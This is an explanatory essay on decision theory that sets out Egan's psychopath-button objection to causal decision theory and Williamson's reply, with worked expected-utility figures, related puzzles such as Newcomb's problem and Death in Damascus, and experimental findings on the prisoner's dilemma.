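# Williamson's defence of causal decision theory against Egan's psychopath button

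## Egan's psychopath button and why causal decision theory says to press it

The psychopath button is a thought experiment in decision theory, the part of philosophy concerned with what it is rational to do when you are unsure how things will turn out. A man named Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths, and he thinks the world would be much better without them. But in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, Egan (2005) adds that "Paul is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button", and that he would much rather live with psychopaths than die. Should he press it?

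Most people think you should not press the button. Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best, can imply that you should, and Andy Egan took this to refute the theory. Egan drafted his paper at the Australian National University, and the *Philosophical Review* published it in 2007. Timothy Luke Williamson, who replied in "Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths" (2021), teaches at Columbia University and was formerly a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. He is not the Oxford epistemologist Timothy Williamson.

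### Two ways to score an act

CDT's main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will go. In both theories, an act's score is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by your credences, which are your degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The theories differ in which credences they use.

To state the difference exactly, Egan borrows a notion from the philosopher David Lewis. A dependency hypothesis is a full description of how the outcomes you care about depend causally on your acts. For a student wondering whether to study, one such hypothesis is that she would pass if she studied and fail if she didn't; another is that she would pass either way. She may not know which of these is true, and her choice has no effect on which is true. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, A for an act,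 c for credence and v for value, the two scores are:

Causal expected utility of A = Σ c(K) × v(K & A)

Evidential expected utility of A = Σ c(K | A) × v(K & A)

The sign Σ means that you add up the terms for every K. CDT and EDT differ only in the first factor. CDT uses c(K), your current credence in the hypothesis K, while EDT uses c(K | A), your credence in K given that you do A. If doing A would be evidence about how the world already is, that evidence changes EDT's score for A but not CDT's.

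Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why many philosophers came to prefer the causal formula. You can take just an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor guessed you would take only that box, and nothing if it guessed you would take both.

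Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and count value in dollars. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. But the million is already either there or not, and your choice can't change that. If q is your present credence that it is there, then under CDT one box is worth 1,000,000q and both boxes are worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

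Some philosophers still defend taking one box, mainly because people who do so end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. Egan had become a causalist because of a more everyday case. Susan enjoys smoking, and she knows that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a single condition tends to cause both. Under EDT, she should abstain, since smoking would be bad news about whether she has the condition. Yet abstaining would not protect her. Egan quotes Lewis's complaint that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

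### The button in numbers

Egan gives no figures for Paul, so some have to be supplied. Put yourself in his place, and let the values be these:

| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Two dependency hypotheses matter here. The first, which is true if you are a psychopath, is that pressing would kill you along with all other psychopaths. The second, which is true if you are not, is that pressing would rid the world of psychopaths and leave you alive. Pressing the button does not turn anyone into a psychopath, so your choice does not affect which hypothesis is true.

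Let p be your credence that you are a psychopath. The causal expected utility of pressing is −30p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 40p. Refraining scores 0 whether or not you are a psychopath, so CDT recommends pressing whenever p is below 1/4. Suppose p is 0.05 before you have made up your mind. Pressing then scores 10 − 2 = 8, and CDT recommends it.

EDT uses your credence that you are a psychopath, conditional on each act. We can set this at 0.8 if you press, in keeping with Paul's confidence that people who press such buttons are psychopaths, and at 0 if you refrain. Pressing then scores 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 10 = −22 and refraining scores 0, so EDT recommends refraining.

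You can coherently be 95% sure that you are not a psychopath, even though pressing the button would make you 80% sure that you are, but only if you think it unlikely that you will press. Your overall credence that you are a psychopath has to equal the average of your credences given each act, weighted by how likely you think each act is. Suppose that refraining would make you certain that you are not a psychopath. If x is your credence that you will press, then 0.8x + 0 × (1 − x) = 0.05, so x = 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, or one chance in sixteen. If refraining would leave you with some suspicion that you were a psychopath, x would have to be smaller. With a 2% suspicion, for example, it would be just under 0.04. Egan makes a similar observation about another of his cases, where the credences are coherent only if the agent thinks she is less likely than not to act.

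So CDT's advice to press depends on your starting out fairly sure that you won't. The case is still legitimate, since most people presumably are fairly sure they wouldn't press such a button. But following the advice would overturn the belief it depends on.

### Decision instability

Suppose you follow CDT and decide to press. Your decision is evidence about you, and it raises your credence that you are a psychopath from 0.05 to 0.8. With 0.8 in the same causal formula, pressing scores 10 − 32 = −22, so under CDT you should not press. If you then decide to refrain, your credence falls to 0, pressing scores 10, and under CDT you should press after all. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the problem this way: the more you lean towards either option, the more reason you have to lean towards the other.

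This situation, in which deciding on an act gives you evidence that another act would be better, is called decision instability. Newcomb's problem doesn't have it. Deciding to take both boxes is evidence that the million isn't there, but taking both still gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever was predicted, so no evidence about the prediction could make taking one box better. With the button, pressing is better if you are not a psychopath and worse if you are, so evidence about whether you are one can change which act you should choose.

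Causalists knew about instability long before Egan. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who did much to establish CDT, discussed an example called Death in Damascus. A man has an appointment with Death and can be in either Damascus or Aleppo at the appointed time. Death's appointment book, which is based on very reliable predictions of the man's movements, already names the city. Whichever city the man settles on, he has evidence that Death will be waiting there.

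Suppose this man has the same stakes as before, 10 for living and −30 for dying, and his credence is 0.8 that Death has correctly foreseen whichever city he chooses. Once he decides on Aleppo, CDT scores Aleppo at −22 and Damascus at 2, and the figures swap if he decides on Damascus. Either way he wishes he were in the other city, and by the same amount. If he thinks he is equally likely to choose either city, CDT scores both at −10 and EDT scores both at −22. It is hard to see what could favour one city over the other, so a theory that fails to pick one is not obviously at fault.

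If you decide to press, refraining then looks better by 22 and you stand to lose your life, whereas if you decide to refrain, pressing then looks better by only 10 and you have at worst left the world as it was. Refraining also has a guaranteed result, which neither city offers in Death in Damascus. This asymmetry seems to make the button a more serious threat to CDT than Death in Damascus is. People have a firm view about which act is right, and CDT picks the other one at p = 0.05.

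Egan attacks the verdict of the plain form of CDT, which takes your credences as they are and recommends the act with the highest score. One response is to require that an act also be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks at least as good as its alternatives once you suppose that you have chosen it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Egan's cases count only against versions of CDT that ignore the evidence an act provides, and versions with a ratifiability test escape the objection. Pressing fails the test because it scores −22 on the supposition that you press. But refraining also fails, because pressing scores 10 on the supposition that you refrain. The test therefore gives Paul no guidance, and the encyclopedia describes what to do when nothing is ratifiable as an open problem. Another response is to deny that Paul should act on his initial credences, and to ask where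 he would end up if he kept deliberating.

### Egan's argument

Egan's case against CDT can be set out in five steps:

1. Do not choose an act that you confidently expect to cause a worse outcome than its alternative.
2. Paul confidently expects pressing to cause a worse outcome than refraining.
3. So Paul should not press.
4. CDT tells Paul to press.
5. A correct theory of rational choice never recommends an irrational act, so CDT is not correct.

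The first premise sounds like common sense, and like something a causalist in particular should accept, since it concerns what acts cause. But it needs a qualification, which Egan adds in a note. A gamble that will probably turn out badly can still be worth taking if the unlikely good result is good enough. If a world without psychopaths were worth 200 to Paul instead of 10, pressing would score 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 200 = 16 even on the supposition that he presses, so the premise should not rule it out. "Worse" therefore has to mean worse on average, taking the stakes into account. On the standard numbers, the qualification makes no difference, because pressing scores −22 and not pressing scores 0.

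Before he decides, Paul's credence that pressing would kill him is only 0.05. He confidently expects disaster only when he supposes that he presses, which raises his credence to 0.8. Egan's second premise requires the 0.8 to count as what Paul expects of pressing, and this is the premise that Williamson rejects.

According to Egan, causalists went wrong by conflating a slogan with the formula that was supposed to make it precise. The slogan is that you should do what you expect to bring about the best results, and the formula compares acts while holding your present views about the causal order fixed. The two agree in Susan's case, where holding her views fixed stops her from treating a mere symptom as a cause. Egan thinks they conflict in Paul's case, because holding his views fixed also stops him from taking into account information about whether pressing would work out well for him. The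 feature that made CDT attractive therefore also produces the bad advice, which makes the problem hard to fix.

He also objects to the general policy behind the advice, and his starkest examples involve time travel and oracles. Suppose you have a time machine and want to save a document that was lost when the library of Alexandria burned. You could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. With able helpers and plenty of time to prepare, you might well believe that if you tried to prevent the fire, you would succeed. But you know that the fire happened and, assuming history has a single fixed course, that any attempt to prevent it fails. CDT can still recommend trying to prevent the fire, because its advice depends on the first belief. Similarly, if an infallible oracle foretells that a rabid dog will bite you, it is sensible to get vaccinated and put on thick clothes, and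 a waste of effort to poison the neighbours' dogs in the hope of avoiding the bite. Egan stresses that the point does not require complete certainty; the more reliable the oracle, the worse the idea of trying to prove it wrong. Still, these examples may not persuade a reader who has no settled views about time machines and oracles, and Egan does not rest the argument on them.

His other main example, Murder Lesion, is more like the button case. Mary is deciding whether to shoot at Alfred. Hitting him would be very good for her, and missing would be very bad. Under CDT, she should shoot, because she currently expects that she would hit him if she did. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim, so shooting would be good evidence that she is going to miss.

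Egan found that some people did not share his sense that Mary would be irrational to shoot, but he reports that "pretty much everyone" has the intuition he needs about the button. This is his impression rather than a count, though his argument needs only one successful counterexample, and he relies most on the button. He did not think the case vindicated EDT, which gives the answer he wants about the button but the wrong answer about Susan's smoking. He concluded that both theories fail, and he had no third theory to replace them.

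## Williamson's reply to the argument, and the case of the two buttons

Williamson's reply goes after Egan's second premise, that Paul confidently expects pressing to cause a worse outcome than refraining. He develops it most fully in his doctoral thesis of October 2021, whose second chapter expands the paper. The question he presses is which credences Paul is using when he "expects" this. On the standard numbers, there are three sets to choose from:

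| | By your present credences | Supposing you press | Supposing you refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 8 | −22 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

You expect pressing to turn out better, given your present credences. This is what a causalist means by "expect", and in this sense the second premise is false.

Egan needs the second set, in which you suppose that you press. But then the first premise must be read the same way, as a rule against choosing an act if, supposing you choose it, you expect it to cause a worse outcome than its alternative. Like the ratifiability test, that rule counts against both pressing and refraining, so it gives Paul no more reason to avoid one than the other.

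You can single out pressing by comparing its score if you press (−22) with refraining's score if you refrain (0), but those are the evidential scores. In Newcomb's problem, the same comparison is between 990,000 and 11,000 and favours leaving $1,000 behind, so a causalist has already rejected this way of comparing options. This is especially awkward for Egan, who does not accept EDT either.

### "Why ain'cha alive?"

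One-boxers ask two-boxers, "why ain'cha rich?" Similarly, one can ask why most people who press the button die if pressing is rational. Williamson answers that it depends on the reference class, meaning the group of people whose outcomes you compare.

Suppose 1,600 people are in Paul's position, each in a separate world with a separate button, in proportions that match the standard numbers. A hundred of them press. Eighty of these are psychopaths and die, and the other twenty gain 10 each, so the pressers average −22. The other 1,500, none of them psychopaths, refrain and average 0. The pressers do much worse, but most of them are psychopaths, so the comparison mixes up the effect of pressing with the kind of person who tends to press. We can avoid this by taking all 1,600 as the reference class and comparing how they would have fared under each act. If everyone had refrained, the average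 would have been 0. If everyone had pressed, 80 people would have lost 30 each and 1,520 would have gained 10 each, for an average of 8.

This reply works less well here than in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whichever group you are in. Pressing is better only if you are not a psychopath. Before you decide, it is reasonable to think of yourself as one of the 1,600, but once you have decided to press, you know that you are one of the hundred. Williamson's answer shows that the death rate among pressers doesn't by itself make pressing irrational, but it doesn't show that you should go on thinking of yourself as one of the 1,600.

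### Stating the asymmetry in causal terms

The diagnosis also leaves out how far each act falls short of the other. If you suppose that you press, pressing is 22 worse than refraining, whereas if you suppose that you refrain, refraining is only 10 worse than pressing. Each figure compares the two acts using a single set of credences, so it concerns what the acts would cause and is not an evidential score. Minimising the shortfall doesn't lead to one-boxing either, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better whichever choice you suppose. A causalist can therefore say that both acts look mistaken once chosen, but that pressing looks more mistaken. I think this is the most serious objection to Williamson's diagnosis.

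J. Dmitri Gallow offers a rationale for this idea in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020). An act can bring news that the world is already good, or news that the act itself is in a position to make the world better. Gallow thinks you should ignore the first kind and heed the second. Susan's abstaining would be news only that she is probably healthy, whereas Paul's pressing would be news that pressing does harm.

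Several other theories reach the same verdict by building on ratifiability. Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to handle Newcomb's problem within an evidential theory, as Brian Skyrms recounts in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990). One simple rule is to choose a ratifiable act if there is one, and otherwise the act with the highest evidential score. Neither of Paul's acts is ratifiable, so the rule compares −22 for pressing with 0 for refraining and recommends refraining. But the rule can go wrong when there are three acts. Suppose Susan can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or abstain, and that choosing either kind of smoking is evidence that she would enjoy the other kind more. No act is ratifiable, so the rule falls back on EDT and tells her to abstain. Johan Gustafsson's "A Note in Defence of Ratificationism" (2011) refines the approach to avoid such results.

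Ralph Wedgwood's 2013 theory compares each outcome with a benchmark for the state of the world you are in. If the benchmark is the average of the available acts' outcomes, it is −15 if you are a psychopath and 5 if you are not. Pressing then scores 0.8 × (−15) + 0.2 × 5 = −11, and refraining scores −5, so you should refrain. These figures are half the shortfalls of 22 and 10. David James Barnett's "Graded Ratifiability" (2022) treats ratifiability as a matter of degree, which also favours refraining.

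Williamson could answer that these theories do not fully capture the intuition either. Suppose a world without psychopaths were worth 30 to Paul instead of 10. Given that he refrains, refraining would fall 30 short of pressing. Given that he presses, pressing would score 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × 30 = −18, only 18 short of refraining. Under a rule that minimises the shortfall, he should therefore press. Yet if he pressed, he would still be 80% sure that he was about to die. People who recoil from the original button would presumably recoil from this one too, and Egan's first premise, as he intends it, rules out pressing in both cases.

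### The second button

Williamson also has an argument that does not depend on what "expects" means. It comes from Arif Ahmed's *Push the Button* (2012). Suppose there is another button, button A, which has exactly the same effects as the psychopath button. The only difference is that pressing button A is no evidence that you are a psychopath. The argument then runs:

1. The two buttons are equally good, because they lead to the same outcome if you are a psychopath and to the same outcome if you are not.
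2. Pressing button A is better than doing nothing.
3. So pressing the psychopath button is better than doing nothing.

The first step relies on causal state-wise dominance, the principle that an act is better if it does better under every dependency hypothesis, and equally good if it does equally well under each. The second step should be uncontroversial. Pressing button A leaves your credence that you are a psychopath at 0.05, so it scores 8 under both CDT and EDT. The conclusion follows by transitivity. If one act is exactly as good as a second act, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

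EDT conflicts with the first step of the argument. It scores button A at 8 and the psychopath button at −22, with doing nothing in between at 0. That ranking is transitive, but it places two buttons with the same effects 30 apart purely because of what pressing them would reveal. An evidentialist won't object to this, but Egan should, since he criticises EDT for recommending that Susan give up smoking because of what smoking would reveal.

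Ahmed concludes that if the intuition about Egan's case is right, preferences in another case must violate transitivity, and that this is untenable. The argument protects CDT only from Egan's kind of case. In the preprint *Smokers and psychos* (2010), Ahmed argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't already refute CDT, Egan's don't either.

In the later book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed adds a small fee for pressing button A. With a fee of 1, the psychopath button is better by 1 whether or not you are a psychopath, so the choice between the buttons has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Schwarz finds it odd that only one button attracts psychopaths when either would kill them. The story seems to need a strong correlation between being a psychopath and following CDT. That makes the case artificial, though no more so than the predictor who fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem.

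Williamson's thesis gives a further version of the reply that relies on causal profiles. An act's causal profile is what it would bring about under each dependency hypothesis. The two buttons have the same profile, and Williamson argues that acts with the same profile count as one act for the purposes of choice. Preferring button A to the psychopath button would then mean preferring an option to itself, which makes no sense. This version relies less on transitivity, since whatever is true of the option is true of it under either description.

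Williamson's reply depends heavily, however, on how we count options. You can press one button without pressing the other, and an evidentialist will say that the difference matters. Someone like Gallow, who wants to know what an act indicates about its own effects, may agree. If the two presses are one act, the probability that you are a psychopath given that you do it has no single value, because it depends on which button you use. Williamson's version shows clearly what a causalist is committed to, but it probably won't persuade anyone who doubts that effects are all that matter.

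### Giving up transitivity

Someone who wants to refrain in Egan's case while treating the two buttons as equally good could give up transitivity. Comparing shortfalls two acts at a time produces an intransitive ranking, in which button A beats doing nothing, doing nothing beats the psychopath button (a shortfall of 10 against 22), and the two buttons tie.

R. A. Briggs proved a theorem in 2010 that suggests the trouble is general. Briggs treats the people you would be after choosing each act as voters. Two conditions look attractive: if all the voters prefer one act to another, it should rank higher, and only the voters who choose one of the two acts being compared should have a say in how those two rank. No transitive ranking can always meet both. To see why, suppose you must take one of three boxes, and a perfect predictor has filled them according to your choice:

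| | If you take X | If you take Y | If you take Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of X | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Value of Y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value of Z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Everyone who takes X or Y thinks X is better than Y. Everyone who takes Y or Z thinks Y is better than Z, and everyone who takes Z or X thinks Z is better than X, so the preferences form a cycle.

CDT keeps transitivity by using your present credences to weigh all three columns at once. So although one could conclude that transitivity is too strong a requirement, a causalist can equally well conclude that voters who choose neither act should be counted after all.

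Williamson has also argued against intransitive preferences more generally. According to *A risky challenge for intransitive preferences* (2023), their defenders must abandon them, deny state-wise dominance, or accept that rationality can oblige you to pay for relabelling a fair lottery's tickets. Suppose you prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and three tickets pay Y, Z and X respectively. Now suppose they are relabelled to pay X, Y and Z. Whichever ticket wins, you get something you prefer to what it paid before, so dominance favours the change, and may favour paying for it. Yet your chance of each prize is still one in three. Denying dominance is an unattractive option for anyone who gave up transitivity to keep the two buttons equal.

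Schwarz instead keeps transitivity but denies that the comparisons belong to a single ranking. If you can only choose between the psychopath button and button A with its fee, CDT favours the psychopath button. Knowing this, you should expect to press it, and so suspect that you are a psychopath, which makes pressing worth −22 on the standard numbers. If you can also do nothing, you should be less sure that you will press, and pressing is worth more. The value of pressing varies with the options available, so you can't carry a preference over from one choice to another. Schwarz grants that the argument succeeds if your beliefs stay fixed. The two-button argument therefore works against people who let Paul rank all three acts by his initial credences, but not against those who think he has to revise them as he deliberates.

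### Giving up dominance

The remaining option is to deny that the buttons are equally good. On Wedgwood's theory, they are not equally good when all three acts are available. With the average as the benchmark, and assuming that doing nothing would still make you certain you are not a psychopath, button A scores about 2.7, doing nothing −6.7 and the psychopath button −7.3. This ranking is transitive and matches the intuition about Egan's case. But button A would still score well above the others if pressing it carried a small fee, so the theory can rank an act first even when it is worse than another under every dependency hypothesis.

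Gallow's proof in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* suggests that this kind of drawback is hard to avoid. The paper uses a causal version of a principle that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. In this version, if your choice has no effect on whether a proposition E is true, and two acts are equally rational supposing E is false, then you can compare them just by supposing E is true. The principle supports the first step of Ahmed's argument, since the buttons are equally good if you are a psychopath and equally good if you aren't.

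Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it can rank your options using only the value of each act in each state and your credence in each state given each act. EDT is stable, but CDT is not, because its rankings also depend on how likely you think you are to perform each act. Gallow proves that no stable theory can satisfy the sure-thing principle, given two modest assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if all its outcomes fall below some level that every outcome of every other option exceeds. The second is that people who are neutral about risk treat an expected amount like a known one.

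The button case illustrates the proof. Suppose the button might be disconnected, so that neither act would make any difference. Your choice doesn't affect the wiring, but if you press, the wire is 80% likely to be cut, while refraining is evidence that it isn't. Pressing now falls short by only 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, and refraining still falls short by 10, so under a rule that minimises the shortfall, you should press. But under the same rule, you should refrain if the button works, and may do either if it doesn't. By the sure-thing principle, you should therefore ignore the possibility that the wire is cut, and refrain.

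More generally, adding possibilities of this sort can shrink either shortfall to any size, and under the sure-thing principle this cannot affect what is rational, so the sizes cannot matter. If the shortfalls of 22 and 10 are each rescaled to 1, pressing and refraining become mirror images, which a stable theory has to rank equally. Gallow's reasoning therefore implies that any stable theory that recommends refraining, as EDT and the shortfall rule do, must violate the principle. To get an outright contradiction, Gallow takes a mirror-image choice and adds a small chance that one act yields 1 and the other yields nothing. By the principle, the first act is now better, but rescaling turns the choice back into the mirror-image one, where neither act is better.

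Gallow does not take this to vindicate CDT, and thinks that those who want stability should learn to live without the principle. Gallow argues that CDT's permission to press is not a real permission, because it lapses as soon as you use it. Gallow illustrates the problem with instability using three doors. Door X is certain to lose you $100 and door P is certain to gain you $100. Door Q has $101 behind it if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would choose X, and nothing otherwise. If you are confident that you will choose X, then according to CDT you should choose Q, but if you do, you will find nothing there.

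## Williamson's reasons to distrust the intuition against pressing

CDT could be consistent and still give bad advice. Most people who hear Egan's story find it obvious that Paul should leave the button alone, and one could reasonably trust that judgement more than any principle about dominance or transitivity. In the thesis, Williamson therefore tries to explain the judgement in ways that don't count against CDT. But finding the source of the judgement doesn't show that it is false unless that source would make people recoil from pressing even if pressing were rational.

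### Dread of death and attachment to the status quo

Some possible sources of the intuition are ordinary biases. People dread death and dwell on the worst thing that could happen. They are also loss-averse: a loss from their present position matters more to them than an equal gain. Pressing might kill Paul, while refraining leaves him where he is, so all these biases favour refraining.

On the standard numbers, the 0.05 chance of death lowers the score for pressing by 1.5, and the 0.95 chance of a better world raises it by 9.5. If loss aversion doubled the weight of the loss, pressing would still be ahead by 6.5. Refraining would score higher only if the loss counted for more than six times its proper weight.

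Dread of death could be strong enough to justify refraining without being a mistake. If dying were worth −200 to Paul instead of −30, the expected utility of pressing would be 9.5 − 10 = −0.5, and CDT would also recommend refraining. Readers who picture their own death instead of using the stipulated value may be thinking of a case like this. Their judgement would then be correct about that case, but it would not conflict with CDT.

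Loss aversion is easier to test, because it depends on which option counts as the status quo. Suppose the button will go off by itself in an hour unless Paul flips a switch, and that only a psychopath would leave the switch alone. If people didn't object to Paul leaving it alone, their objection to pressing must have come from the way Egan framed the choice. But I suspect most people would want him to flip the switch.

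Williamson also remarks that people reportedly have weaker intuitions about Murder Lesion, Egan's similarly structured case of Mary and Alfred. Mary's own life isn't at stake, so dread of death could explain the difference. This is weak evidence, since it rests on informal reports and the cases differ in other ways. To see the problem with shooting, you have to keep track of a lesion that affects both Mary's decision and her aim, whereas the link between pressing the button and being a psychopath is easy to grasp.

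### A causal theory that allows caution

Disliking risk may also be reasonable. CDT is mainly a view about which probabilities to use in scoring an act. Taking a plain average is a further assumption, and Williamson points out that a causalist can give it up.

One reason to give up the intuition against pressing is the certainty effect, the special appeal of a guaranteed outcome, which the economist Maurice Allais made famous. In one example, you choose between two lotteries with a hundred tickets each. The first pays 1 on every ticket. The second pays 2 on ten tickets, 1 on eighty-nine and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure 1. If those eighty-nine tickets pay nothing in either lottery, many of the same people switch to the second, although its average payout is higher by 0.09 in both choices.

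Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this pattern. For an act with two possible outcomes, her score is:

Risk-weighted utility = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and r represents your attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, you get the plain average. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of something better counts as only 25%. With r(p) = p² and the formula extended to three outcomes, the sure lottery scores 1 and its rival scores 0.9901. After the change, they score 0.0121 and 0.02 respectively.

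Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applies the theory to the button. He assigns death a utility of −1,000 and a world without psychopaths 100, and sets Paul's credence that he is a psychopath at 0.05. The plain average for pressing is 45, so ordinary CDT recommends it. With r(p) = p², pressing scores −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.9025 = −7.25, so the cautious causalist refrains. Solomon concludes that causalists have a reply whether or not they think risk aversion is rational. If they do, they can adopt a version of CDT that agrees with the intuition, and if they don't, they can dismiss the intuition along with the preferences in Allais's lotteries.

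The result depends on the figures. On this report's standard numbers, pressing has a value of −30 + 40 × 0.9025 = 6.1 under the same risk function, so even the cautious causalist presses. Making refraining better would take a risk function like r(p) = p⁶, which treats a 50% chance of a good outcome as if it were less than 2%.

Solomon developed the reply for a different example, the Frustrater, which comes from Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. You can take an envelope containing $40, or one of two opaque boxes, A and B. The Frustrater, a reliable predictor, has filled the boxes so as to thwart you:

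| | It predicted A | It predicted B | It predicted the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope, but ordinary CDT never recommends it. The two boxes hold $100 between them whatever the prediction was, so their expected values add up to 100 and at least one must be worth 50 or more, which is above the envelope's 40. With the risk function r(p) = p², the envelope can score highest. If your credence is 0.5 that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 0.25 for each box, each box scores 31.25 and the envelope 40.

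But risk-averse CDT does not always favour the envelope. If you are sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope, each box looks like a nearly certain $50, so you should take one. Solomon accepts this, because you can defend the envelope whatever your attitude to risk only by treating your choice as evidence of the prediction, as EDT does. He also admits that risk aversion does not help in a variant of Death in Damascus where you can let a coin choose your city and Death cannot foresee how it will land. Ahmed thinks it is obvious that you should use the coin, but a risk-averse causalist who thinks Death equally likely to be in either city has no reason to prefer it, because every option has the same best and worst outcomes. Solomon finds this reassuring, since he would distrust an explanation that fitted every hard case.

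The button case gives a further reason to doubt that the intuition comes from risk aversion. A cautious causalist considers Paul's initial credence that he is a psychopath, not what pressing would reveal. If that credence were 0.01 instead of 0.05 in Solomon's version, pressing would score about 78, and a cautious causalist could press. But most people would presumably still object to pressing if it remained strong evidence that Paul is a psychopath.

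Button A has the same effects as the psychopath button, but pressing it is no evidence of psychopathy. It is just as risky by Paul's initial credences, so risk aversion and dread of death should make people equally reluctant to press it. If they would happily press button A, neither explanation fully accounts for their reluctance to press the psychopath button. If they wouldn't, their reluctance counts against the second step of Ahmed's two-button argument, which is that pressing button A is better than doing nothing. Williamson can therefore offer the explanations to some readers and the argument to others, but not both to the same reader.

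### Could anyone be in Paul's position?

Williamson also thinks the case is too unrealistic for our reactions to be reliable. Paul has to regard the deaths of a great many people as a benefit. He also needs strong evidence that he isn't a psychopath, or CDT won't recommend pressing, yet the single fact that he presses has to outweigh all that evidence.

On the standard numbers, the odds that Paul is a psychopath are 1 to 19 before he decides and 4 to 1 if he presses, so pressing must be 76 times as likely for a psychopath as for anyone else. Suppose Paul can also look back on a lifetime of remorse and close friendships, and that his initial credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.001. If pressing is the same strength of evidence as before, it raises that credence to about 0.07. Pressing then scores about 7 even given that he presses, so EDT recommends it too. To raise his credence to 0.8,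 pressing would have to be about 4,000 times as likely for a psychopath as for anyone else.

One could reply that Egan can stipulate any evidence he likes in a thought experiment, so long as Paul's credences are coherent. But the argument also depends on our judgement that pressing is irrational, and Egan can't stipulate that readers will take the evidence as described. Some readers may be unable to set aside the thought that someone about to kill thousands of strangers is obviously a psychopath. They would in effect give Paul a high credence from the start that he is a psychopath, in which case he should refrain according to CDT.

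A milder version of the case would be quite realistic. If Paul's credence that he is a psychopath were 0.2 and pressing would raise it to 0.3, pressing would score 2 beforehand and −2 on the supposition that he presses. Psychopaths would only have to be about 1.7 times as likely to press as other people, which would make pressing an ordinary sort of evidence. But few people would have a firm intuition about such a close call. The intuition is strong only when pressing looks tempting beforehand and terrible on the supposition that he presses, and pressing must then be extraordinarily strong evidence that he is a psychopath.

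There is a similar debate about whether Newcomb's problem could really arise. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that it could, given ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose. The predictor needn't be very good, since with $1,000,000 and $1,000 at stake, EDT recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But one of Neal's conditions is that nothing you know about yourself, including how your deliberation is going, should change how accurate you take the prediction to be, given your choice. Paul has to meet a similar condition, since what he knows of his own character must not cancel the evidence pressing would give him that he is a psychopath.

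Neal also considers "Newcomb insurance", a variant with a sequence of decisions in which CDT can become unstable. He argues that this variant could be realised only by fantastic means, such as a machine that simulates your thoughts. This gives Williamson some support, since a familiar puzzle can be realistic while an unstable variant is not. But it doesn't show that every unstable case is fantastic, and the mild version of the button suggests that some are not.

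### Correlation, causation and the prisoner's dilemma

Williamson also suggests that people confuse correlation with causation. Pressing is a sign that Paul is a psychopath, and it is easy to feel that pressing would make him one.

Psychologists have found something that looks like this confusion in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that only 3% of people cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, and 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, but 37% cooperated when they didn't know the other's choice.

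Oddly, many people were willing to defect when they knew the other player's choice, whichever it was, but not when they didn't know it. Shafir and Tversky discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing that they can. Shafir and Tversky interpret choices in Newcomb's problem similarly.

Later results are mixed. *Brainwave Phase Stability* tabulates seven prisoner's dilemma experiments. In four of them, people defected less when they didn't know the other player's choice than in either of the other conditions, but in three they did not. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, found the effect again in 72 students, though it was smaller:

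| Share who cooperated | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Xin and colleagues | 19.9% | 30.1% | 35.9% |

Xin and colleagues used response times to separate an initial leaning towards cooperation from the deliberation that follows. Shifts in the initial leaning accounted for about a third of what their model explained, which suggests that generosity is part of the explanation. But on average, that leaning was no stronger when the other player's choice was unknown than when the other player was known to cooperate, so it doesn't explain why people cooperated more when they didn't know.

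An evidentialist can say that the pattern that looks like magical thinking involves no confusion, because it is what EDT recommends. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to you, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 4 and cooperating alone 0. If you think the other player is 80% likely to choose as you do, cooperating scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 under EDT and defecting scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Once you know what the other player did, your choice is no longer evidence about it, so EDT recommends defecting. This reading has some independent support. According to *Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, players tend to guess that others will do what they themselves intend to do, and some researchers attribute this partly to evidential reasoning.

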